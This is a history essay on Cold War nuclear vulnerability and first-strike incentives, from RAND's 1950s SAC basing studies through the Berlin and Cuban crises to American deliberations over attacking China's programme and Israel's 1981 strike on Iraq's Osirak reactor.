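The bombers that worried the planning staff belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the air force that would have fought a nuclear war. In the mid-1950s, most of SAC's aircraft stood on about 30 airfields in the United States, all too large to hide, and one nuclear bomb could wreck every aircraft parked on an airfield. The Soviet Union could therefore have destroyed most of SAC's aircraft with several dozen bombs, even if it had fewer bombers than SAC, provided the bombs arrived before the crews could take off.

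Early ballistic missiles had much the same weakness. They stood above ground, where a bomb exploding several miles away could disable them, and their crews had to load liquid oxygen shortly before launch because it boils away. They also gave the other side's forces less warning of an attack. A missile could reach an American base from the Soviet Union in about half an hour, while a bomber took hours.

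### Where to keep the bombers

The air force began asking RAND about its bases in 1951. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) asked which system of bases would give the bombers of 1956–61 the most striking power for the money if the Soviet Union attacked the bases. They considered four distances: from the base to its targets, to good entry points in the Soviet air defences, to its supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could reach it. A base close to the Soviet Union saves fuel but is also close to Soviet bombers.

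They started from an air force plan for about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the American bases were at least 3,300 miles from the main Soviet targets. Under the plan, nearly all combat-ready medium bombers would have moved overseas once war began. Five-sixths of the overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar gave little warning. A single 40-kiloton bomb would have destroyed or badly damaged at least 80 per cent of the exposed aircraft on most bases.

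The team compared four ways of running the force: from bases near the Soviet Union, from bases further back, from the United States with refuelling in the air, and from the United States with brief stops overseas to refuel on the ground. Each had to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets. Refuelling in the air made a campaign about 3.2 times as expensive as refuelling on the ground. Bases near the Soviet Union looked reasonable if the enemy attacked them with only 30 bombs, but at 120 bombs they cost as much as refuelling in the air. Brief ground stops worked best. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on a base near Soviet territory, so an attacker would probably hit an empty airfield.

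The bases at home needed warning. In one surprise attack that the team examined, with 120 bombs committed against SAC, SAC lost 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers. With adequate warning, it lost less than 20 per cent. In a force of 1,600, 240 to 400 bombers would survive the surprise attack, and more than 1,280 would survive with adequate warning.

Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore wanted SAC to evacuate its bases automatically whenever radar picked up enough unidentified aircraft, with a trigger so sensitive that it might go off two or three times a year. Because this would have been reckless if taking off had meant going to war, they recommended separating the plan for saving the bombers from the plan for using them. A radar operator who mistook a seagull for a bomber, as in Schelling's example, would then cause only an expensive exercise. SAC's later "fail-safe" procedure followed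 the same principle by requiring bombers that took off on a warning to turn back unless they received a further order to attack.

### What a surprise attack might have done

RAND then examined the bases in the United States more closely. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) describes a hypothetical Soviet attack that year with 148 bombers, about two-thirds of them ageing Bulls, which were copies of an American Second World War bomber. The bombers fly in low at night through gaps in the radar, and many crews fly one-way missions, heading afterwards for Mexico or a waiting submarine. Despite breakdowns, navigation errors and losses, 102 bombs explode on their targets, and SAC loses 95 per cent of its aircraft. Bases get about 30 minutes' warning on average, and many get practically none.

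Four hours of warning would have saved most of the aircraft, but at most 12 per cent would have left ready for combat. The rest would have lacked crews, bombs or fuel, and a second wave of 100 bombers could have attacked the airfields where they were being crewed, armed or fuelled. The first wave used only about a fifth of the estimated Soviet bomber force.

Missiles made the problem worse. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, had already warned that the planned defences of the bombers would be useless against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning. The missile did not even have to be accurate. The chance that one missile destroys its target is approximately

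P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²),

where R is the distance at which the explosion still destroys the target and C is the distance from the aiming point within which half the missiles land. For a one-megaton warhead against parked bombers, R was about 4.5 nautical miles. With C at 5 miles, which is very poor accuracy, the chance is still about 43 per cent. RAND put it at about 40 per cent, and calculated that 250 such missiles could damage some 70 per cent of SAC's bombers and tankers in 1961, even if fewer than half of them worked and a third of SAC was on 15-minute alert.

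The first American intercontinental missiles would have been no safer. The air force planned to have 120 of them by 1960–61. If it put them in three large complexes without shelters, 24 Soviet missiles could be expected to destroy 80 per cent of them, or four American missiles for every Soviet one fired. At that rate, every missile used in a first strike would put the attacker further ahead. RAND wrote that an enemy facing a large but unprotected SAC "could win if and only if he struck first."

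The report recommended about fifty measures, including more radar in the south, quicker evacuation, spare airfields, and shelters for aircraft and crews. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Adding more bombers to the same airfields would have done little to strengthen deterrence, because the same bombs could have destroyed them too.

### Owning weapons and being able to strike back

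Most of this work was secret, but Wohlstetter made the argument public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in Foreign Affairs (Wohlstetter, 1959). He argued that the hydrogen bomb would prevent general war only if the victim of a surprise attack could still hit back, and that owning the weapons did not guarantee this. Many politicians and writers at the time believed that the bomb had more or less abolished general war, since neither side could start one and survive. In *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) credit Wohlstetter and a few colleagues with introducing the distinction between "first-strike" and "second-strike" capability.

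The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly for the Soviet Union even if it had 10,000 missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter asked how many of the ten bombers would survive an attack. Even if each stood at a separate site, in a shelter that could be destroyed only if it lay inside a bomb crater, the attacker could send 1,000 missiles to each site. If each missile had only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying the shelter, the bomber's chance of surviving would be about one in a million. Few bombers would be in the air when the attack came. SAC's aircraft averaged 31 hours of flying a month in 1956, about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights were without bombs.

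Wohlstetter listed survival as one of six requirements for a force meant to strike back. The force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach its targets, get past the enemy's defences, and destroy targets that might be protected by shelters. A weapon could meet one requirement and fail another, as with submarines, which were easy to hide but hard to reach with an order.

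Soviet leaders might have had reason to run such a risk. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the longer version of the essay, points out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. Its leaders might come to expect smaller losses from a well-planned first strike. If they also faced defeat in a local war, a revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack, striking first might look like the smaller risk. There is no evidence here that they ever thought so, but the reasoning shows that a good deal depended on how much of SAC would survive a first strike.

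### Plans to strike first in time

American commanders could also have tried to save their bombers by attacking as soon as they believed a Soviet attack was coming. RAND argued in a 1956 report that this would not work. Intelligence would rarely be clear enough. Of the signals of an approaching attack, the report said, "We can state, unequivocally, that they will be equivocal." The country's leaders would also need to discuss the decision at length, which risked revealing the plan, and SAC would need protection in the meantime.

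The best-known story on the subject concerns General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded SAC until the summer of 1957. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that LeMay spoke that September with Robert Sprague, a member of a presidential panel on defence. LeMay told him that secret reconnaissance flights would show him if Soviet bombers were gathering for an attack, and that he would then destroy them on the ground. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy. Kaplan's account appears to rest on Sprague's memory of a private conversation from long before, so it is better evidence of LeMay's attitude than of any plan to act without the president.

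*A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) summarises a speech in which LeMay, then SAC's commander, called for immediate attacks on 954 targets, including bomber bases, command centres and weapon stores. He thought professional soldiers feared losing their nuclear forces more than losing their cities. But bombing an airfield achieves most while the enemy's bombers are still on it, so a force with LeMay's targets had a strong reason to strike early, even if its commander meant only to deter.

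The United States officially rejected preventive war, but in December 1958 an air force colonel, Brian Gunderson, told a committee preparing a study of nuclear war that this did not oblige the country to wait for a devastating blow. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reproduces his briefing, along with a November 1954 study. In that study, American analysts recognized that their own bombers might frighten the Soviets into starting a war. They imagined a Soviet attack in 1957 in which Soviet leaders struck first because they expected an American one.

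### The missile gap

The strongest reason to doubt the vulnerability studies is that their forecasts were far off. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American analysts estimated that it could build hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the idea with boasts. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had about 20 launch pads for such missiles.

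The bomber forecasts were wrong too. RAND's imagined attacks for 1961 used 250 intercontinental missiles in one case and 300 to 500 heavy bombers in others, and RAND had described its estimates of Soviet strength as reasonable to low. In a White House memorandum of September 1961, the economist Carl Kaysen estimated that the Soviet Union had about 70 heavy bombers.

This criticism applies less to the attack RAND described for 1956, which relied mainly on old bombers that the Soviet Union already had. That attack would still have been extraordinarily difficult, because nearly 150 crews would have had to cross oceans at night and reach their entry points within a short time of each other, without anyone noticing the preparations. RAND's engineers and air force officers allowed for many failures, but they were working on maps, and no Soviet leader could have rehearsed the whole operation. RAND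 also had little evidence of what Soviet leaders intended, as opposed to what Soviet aircraft could do.

Wohlstetter had criticised politicians for counting weapons on each side, since a larger force could be just as exposed as a smaller one, so his central argument did not depend on a missile gap. By 1961, the Soviet force was the more exposed one. Its bombers and missiles were few, unprotected and slow to get ready, while the United States had "a runaway lead in land-based missiles", according to The American Prospect (1994). The danger the analysts had described was real, but it was the United States that had the opportunity to strike first.

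### A small first strike for the Berlin crisis

In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded a settlement of West Berlin's status by December. Western forces there were deep inside East Germany and heavily outnumbered. If fighting on the ground went badly, President Kennedy would have to choose between accepting defeat and using SIOP-62, the only U.S. nuclear war plan.

*Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961) examined an attack by the full American force, which carried 3,423 weapons for 1,077 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. By official estimates, the attack would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population, well over 100 million people. Soviet radar would detect such a large force on its way, so some Soviet weapons would probably be heading for American and European cities before the bombs fell. Kaysen asked whether this was an appropriate next step after the defeat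 of three divisions on the road to Berlin.

Kaysen's alternative was a much smaller surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 targets: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 forward bases where they could refuel, and 16 aiming points at no more than eight missile sites. The first wave would attack the 62 targets at the home bases and missile sites. Forty-one bombers would be enough if 21 of them could each hit two neighbouring targets, but 55 would have to set off to allow for a quarter dropping out. They would fly in low at widely separated points and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Other aircraft would hit the forward bases an hour later. Kaysen thought the first raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities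 would be safe for as long as American cities were.

The memorandum acknowledged that only four of the eight possible missile sites could be targeted at the time, that the allowance for losses was arbitrary, and that some bombers or submarines might escape. A few surviving megatons aimed at New York, Chicago and other large cities could kill between 5 and 13 million Americans. Soviet missiles that threatened Europe were not among the first targets.

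Timing was another difficulty. Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles, and was told that it would take up to three hours from routine standby but only five to ten minutes if crews were on alert and the missiles were fuelled. Kaysen's raid was meant to follow a battle over Berlin that had gone wrong, and by then Soviet crews would surely have been on alert. The raid was most likely to succeed before the fighting started, when there was less reason to launch it.

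Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, documents the government's discussion of the idea. On 20 September Kennedy met General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, who doubted that the Soviet Union had so few missiles. Power advised that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. The record shows no comment from Kennedy on this advice. In October General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan and in effect rejected Kaysen's. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter of a book about Paul Nitze, reports that Nitze, the main drafter of NSC 68 and by then a Pentagon official, also opposed limited nuclear options for Berlin.

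Lemnitzer's reason shows how exposed forces can limit a president's choices. He accepted that flexibility was desirable, but argued that forces which might not survive an attack had to be used quickly. Kaysen had noticed the same fear among the planners. They thought one large plan that everybody already knew was safer, because a surprise attack might destroy most of the bombers and cut off their commanders. Kaysen also worried that leaders might refuse to believe an alarm was false once SAC had taken off, because they would dread the roughly eight hours its aircraft would need on the ground after turning back before they could fly again.

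The crisis eased without any of this being tested. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October 1961. Four days later, in a speech approved by Kennedy, deputy secretary of defence Roswell Gilpatric said the United States could retaliate so heavily that a Soviet attack would be "an act of self-destruction". He also hinted that Washington knew how weak the Soviet missile force was. The speech may have made Khrushchev more cautious over Berlin, but it also showed him that his bluff had failed. He could not quickly build hundreds of long-range missiles, but he had plenty of shorter-range ones.

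### Cuba and the days before the missiles were ready

Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. In the familiar account, which Schwarz (2013) disputes in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Soviet move was unprovoked. Khrushchev had planned to deploy two types of missile: the medium-range SS-4, which could reach Washington, and the SS-5, which could reach most of the United States. Historians still disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much to make up for his shortage of intercontinental missiles.

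The argument for an air strike depended on when the missiles would become operational. At the first day's meetings Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, urged that any strike come before then, because afterwards nobody could promise to destroy all the missiles before some were fired. The deputy director of the CIA thought that they might be fully operational within two weeks, and that a single one might be ready much sooner. The reasoning was the same as for a preventive attack, but on a scale of days instead of years. Advisers who wanted to strike had to hurry, because a blockade would give Soviet crews time to finish their work.

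Even a quick strike could not remove the danger. According to McNamara's notes in the Cold War International History Project (2024), General Walter Sweeney, the commander of the air force's tactical bombers, described a plan on 21 October for hundreds of sorties on the first day but could not guarantee that they would destroy every missile. General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the best the military could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. If each of 24 launchers had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all 24 would be about 8 per cent, and one surviving missile might be enough to destroy an American city.

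Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. By 27 October the CIA believed that five of the six SS-4 sites were fully operational and that the sixth would be ready the next day, which meant 24 missiles that could be fired six to eight hours after an order. The SS-5s never arrived. Washington's chance to strike before any of the missiles were ready was therefore already shrinking when Kennedy learned of them, and it was almost gone by the time the crisis ended.

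Washington lacked much of the information it needed. American intelligence never confirmed that there were nuclear warheads on the island. According to The New York Review of Books, the first had arrived on 4 October, twelve days before Kennedy heard about the missiles, and all the warheads for both types were there by 28 October. Reconnaissance aircraft never found all the SS-4s. About 40,000 Soviet troops were also in Cuba, several times the American estimate, with short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. The chapter on Nitze concludes that the harsher action he favoured would have brought nuclear attacks on American forces there. That may be too certain, since Moscow had ordered its commander not to use nuclear weapons without permission. But a commander under heavy attack, with his communications failing, would have had strong reasons to use them before he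 lost them.

On 24 October SAC went to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for imminent nuclear war, according to a memorandum by LeMay in Burr's documentary history. SAC kept more bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. A Soviet observer might have mistaken these bombers for the start of an American attack.

### The Jupiters in Turkey

The United States had its own missiles near the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s it agreed to place intermediate-range Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, largely to reassure its allies after the Soviets launched Sputnik. Fifteen Jupiters were in Turkey in 1962.

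In Ellsberg's framework, exposed missiles like these gave both sides more reason to strike first. In the RAND version of his essay, Wohlstetter adds that a decision to retaliate might come too late because two governments would have to agree before firing. He also argues that a Soviet leader could reasonably take the missiles as a sign that the United States meant to strike first, even if it did not.

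On 27 October, during the crisis, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiters from Turkey in return for the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. Kennedy's advisers thought an American air strike on Cuba might lead to a Soviet attack on the Jupiters, which could force NATO to respond. McNamara suggested making the Jupiters inoperable before any strike on Cuba, so that Soviet commanders would have less reason to hit them. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within a few months. Khrushchev announced the Soviet withdrawal the next day. The Jupiters were gone by April 1963, and Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean replaced them.

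### What made waiting safer

The Polaris submarines did the most to weaken the case for striking first. The navy had argued in the 1950s that a nuclear-powered submarine was the only missile launcher sure to survive even in small numbers, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. A Soviet planner who could not find the submarines could not prevent retaliation, however well a strike on the airfields went. This raised what Ellsberg called the critical risk for Soviet leaders. The submarines also meant that American leaders no longer had to decide within minutes whether an alarm was genuine. Wohlstetter had noted that communication was their weak point at the time. These benefits also depend on the submarines staying hidden, which AI might one day make harder.

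Silos protected missiles because attacking missiles were inaccurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-megaton warhead must land within one nautical mile of an underground missile to destroy it. If half the attacker's missiles land within 5 miles of their aiming point, the formula gives each about a 2.7 per cent chance, so the attacker needs 25 for an even chance of destroying one silo. In RAND's 1956 report, 24 missiles would have destroyed 96 in unsheltered complexes. Silos lose this advantage as missiles become more accurate. If half land within 2 miles, the attacker needs only four for an even chance, and if half land within one mile, only one.

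Dispersal had a similar purpose. An attacker gains by striking if one warhead can destroy a whole squadron, but may end up with fewer left than the victim if each missile takes at least one warhead to destroy. But an enemy can overcome dispersal by building more bombs, as Wohlstetter and colleagues had pointed out, so it worked best with silos. RAND's 1959 *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended hardened sites for the Atlas missile and discussed moving Minuteman missiles on land.

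Minuteman, which began to enter service during the Cuban crisis, used solid fuel, so its crews did not have to load propellant before launch. Loading takes time, and in a crisis an enemy might mistake it for preparation to attack. Minuteman crews could wait for better information and still launch within about a minute. This benefit depended on leaders being willing to wait, because the same speed made it possible to launch on a false warning before anybody had checked it.

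During the Cuban crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive, and both leaders resorted to radio broadcasts and private go-betweens. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link, which opened that August. It let a leader ask about an alarming movement or explain one, though it did nothing to protect weapons. In Ellsberg's terms, such exchanges could lower each side's estimate of the chance that the other was about to attack, if it believed what it was told.

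The United States had large numbers of missiles in submarines and silos several years before the Soviet Union did, so for much of the 1960s Soviet commanders had more reason than American ones to fear a first strike. Even so, the United States was losing its chance of winning a nuclear war without severe damage. In 1962 the committee that studied nuclear war for the National Security Council still expected the United States to keep its superiority in two scenarios. A year later, according to National Security Archive documents, it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

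## Attacks considered and carried out on unfinished nuclear programmes

Kennedy drew that conclusion about an existing Soviet arsenal. China was still working on its first bomb, so American officials could still try to prevent it. They considered an attack in 1963 and 1964 but decided to wait. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted at an attack of their own. Israel bombed unfinished reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's much larger programme in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

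What an attack can achieve depends partly on how the target makes its bomb material. A state can produce plutonium in a reactor's fuel and separate it in a chemical plant, or it can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent to about 90 per cent. A reactor is a single large building that takes years to replace. Modern enrichment plants use centrifuges, which a state can divide among several sites, hide underground and replace more quickly.

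### American plans against China

One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that the president expected China's first nuclear test to be remembered as the "most significant and worst event" of the decade. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that officials did much more than talk about an attack, although Bundy later claimed that the White House had only talked and never seriously planned one.

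In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. These ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on the nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear strike. Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum as acting chairman, thought open force was unrealistic. He believed China might sign a treaty and then break it, and that if the United States acted alone, China might well retaliate and the war might spread. He thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated.

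The Soviet Union had stopped helping the Chinese programme, and the two Communist powers were quarrelling openly. In May Bundy invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to discuss the Chinese bomb privately. Dobrynin changed the subject to an American plan for a NATO missile force, which would have given West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then wrote a paper on steps the United States and the Soviet Union could take together, beginning with Soviet persuasion and ending with joint air strikes. Kennedy asked whether the United States could give up the NATO force in return for Soviet help, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

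Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that the possibility of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities came up at a White House meeting on 21 June. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) compares the diary with the official published record, which leaves the passage out.

In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test ban talks in Moscow, to explore Khrushchev's "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" against China's nuclear programme. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant military action. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without it shouted the loudest. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and any leak about plans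 against China would have damaged Khrushchev's standing in the Communist movement.

American officials then considered acting without Moscow. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to set the programme back as far as possible with conventional bombing. They finished the plan in December, but it needed so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants instead.

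In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington and suggested a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without the Chinese shooting down their aircraft. The Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba had failed two years earlier, and Kennedy wanted better intelligence before trying anything similar. That autumn a Taiwanese pilot tried and failed to fly an American U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou. American analysts believed the site contained a plutonium reactor and wanted to know whether it was already running, since the Americans would not bomb a running reactor.

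### The official who doubted the danger

Senior officials had no thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change until October 1963, when Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, wrote one. Johnson argued that the bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back. Chinese leaders would therefore be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. But he expected them to hope that the bomb would weaken the will of America's Asian allies, so he recommended reassuring those allies and keeping enough conventional forces in the region.

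Walt Rostow, the head of the planning staff, added that China might become more cautious to preserve its few weapons. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure has the opposite effect, although it also starts from a small, exposed force. An owner has a reason to fire early if it expects an attack whatever it does, but a reason to be careful if it can avoid an attack by not provoking one.

In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on attacking the programme. He saw one large advantage in preventing a Chinese bomb, because India would then have less reason to build its own and Japan might not follow. But an American air attack would need many sorties, Taiwan lacked the means for an air attack, and the CIA had no agents in China who could carry out an attack. A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could badly damage a plant but not destroy it completely. If more than one plant mattered, the raids would have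 to be nearly simultaneous.

Even a successful attack would only delay China's programme, perhaps by four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson concluded that the threat did not justify these risks. Rusk sent the president a summary advising against an attack, except possibly in response to major Chinese aggression.

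Not everybody agreed. Bundy thought that an earlier summary of Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, wrote in December 1964 that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. He also thought that Johnson had given too little weight to discouraging other countries from building bombs.

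### A uranium bomb and the decision to wait

Johnson had warned that the United States might not know all the targets, and American analysts also misjudged the ones they knew about. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first American and Soviet bombs had, but Chinese scientists were building a uranium bomb. Baotou made a uranium compound for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou and had no plutonium reactor. The analysts thought the Lanzhou plant was too small and behind schedule, but it produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964. After that, a raid on Baotou alone would probably not have stopped the first test.

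Satellite photographs from August 1964 showed a tower at the Lop Nur test site. The CIA still expected no test before 1965, because it estimated that China could not have enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, disagreed. He doubted that China would have built the tower unless it planned to test soon, and an agent had reported that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had spoken of a test in October.

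On 15 September Bundy, Rusk, McNamara and the head of the CIA agreed that letting the test happen was better than attacking without provocation. They kept the option of bombing the plants if war broke out for another reason, and they wanted to approach Moscow once more. President Lyndon Johnson approved. When Bundy saw Dobrynin ten days later, the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it did not matter to either of their countries. China tested its bomb on 16 October, the day after CIA scientists had predicted a test within six to eight months. To Seaborg's surprise, the fallout showed that the bomb was made of uranium.

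The timing of the decision makes Johnson's motives hard to separate. The presidential election was weeks away, and he was campaigning as the candidate of peace. He also wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. The planning papers show that the arguments against an attack were available to him, but not how much of this material he had read. Burr and Richelson (2001) published the released documents, including Bundy's note of the September meeting, in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*.

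Some US officials still considered striking first after China's nuclear test. In the spring of 1965, naval intelligence thought China was only a few years from having a missile submarine, and navy officials, including Paul Nitze, proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. Burr and Richelson conclude that Robert Johnson's forecast of a cautious China proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears.

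### Soviet hints of a strike in 1969

China was usually cautious, but on 2 March 1969 some 300 Chinese soldiers, who had dug in overnight on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, ambushed a Soviet border patrol. Soviet forces hit back two weeks later, and fighting continued along the border into the summer. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, but it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Mao told a visitor that China was still, in a sense, a non-nuclear power.

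In June 1969 Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. Soviet officials also asked the Communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy how they would react to an attack. On 18 August, over lunch in Washington, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked the State Department official William Stearman what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that the United States would be very concerned and would want to stay out of any conflict. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the American record of the conversation.

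American officials disagreed about what the question meant. William Rogers, the secretary of state, told President Nixon that it was probably mere curiosity and put the chance of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". State Department analysts raised much the same objections as Robert Johnson had in 1964, that Soviet forces could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China could rebuild, and that a long war might follow. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought that Soviet officials would not ask such a question lightly. In late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean that aircraft are being prepared for an attack.

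CNA's *Sino Soviet Border Conflict*, a study by an American research institute, interprets the hints as an attempt to frighten China into border talks. The evidence fits that reading, because Moscow kept proposing talks and told so many foreigners about a possible attack that China was bound to hear of it. But preparing a convincing bluff looks much like preparing an attack, and Burr notes that the Soviet archives may be needed to tell which Moscow was doing.

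The Soviet threat worked only after others repeated it. On 27 August the head of the CIA told reporters about the Soviet inquiries, and within a day Chinese leaders ordered mobilisation along the border and set up a group to plan the evacuation of cities. As CNA shows, they threatened to answer even a limited strike with a long ground war, fought by a nation of 700 million, rather than relying on their few nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Most Soviet specialists did not expect Chinese nuclear retaliation, but they did fear China's army. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the prospect of a Chinese invasion terrified the Soviet leadership, though his memoir is controversial.

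China agreed to talks, which opened in October. The crisis also pushed China towards the United States, an outcome Soviet leaders had good reason to avoid.

### The strike on Iraq in 1981

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but began considering building a bomb in 1971. It asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core with explosives before it left France.

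On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had run. The Israeli government said the reactor would have started up in July or September, and that bombing it after that would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. American officials had worried about the same thing at Baotou. Israel's deadline was therefore the reactor's start-up, which was weeks or months away, although most estimates put an Iraqi bomb much further off.

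In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter collected forecasts of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The last column below divides 5 kilograms by each forecast. The most sophisticated kind of bomb needs roughly that much plutonium, though Iraq might have needed more.

| Source of the forecast | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
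| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | about 15 months |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical. Shortly after the attack, it estimated that Iraq would most likely take 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. These forecasts don't include the time needed to turn the plutonium into a weapon, and the longer ones already assume that Iraq would have evaded all inspections.

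### Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb

Many American and Israeli officials credit the raid with keeping Iraq from having a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former official at the National Security Council, argues that any delay was enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed permanently ended Iraq's nuclear programme.

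Reiter doubts there was much to delay. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and international inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. To make plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move uranium rods weighing up to 20 kilograms in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without anyone noticing. It would also have used up fuel faster than its research could explain, and France could have cut off the supply. France was already planning to switch to a fuel less suitable for making plutonium.

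Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could obstruct them. It had kept inspectors out for months after an Iranian air raid on the site in 1980, and it could have blacked out the cameras by claiming wartime need. Reiter answers that some French technicians had stayed during those months and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. This answer is persuasive as long as France remained willing to report cheating and stop deliveries. It is less so if Iraq had expelled everyone and raced for a bomb, although the fuel it held would have limited its progress.

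A separate dispute concerns Saddam's response to the attack. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) argues that it triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, mainly uranium enrichment. Despite gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb a decade later. According to Reiter, however, Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, before the attack. Both accounts can be right if that order had not yet produced an organised effort. But if Saddam had already decided to build a bomb, the strike may have changed the pace and secrecy of the work more than its purpose.

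The strike could have made building a bomb harder and still brought the bomb closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old route needed 10 units of work and Iraq was doing one a year, so it would have finished in 10 years. If the strike tripled the work to 30 units but led Iraq to quadruple its effort, Iraq would finish in 7.5 years. If Iraq only doubled its effort, it would need 15.

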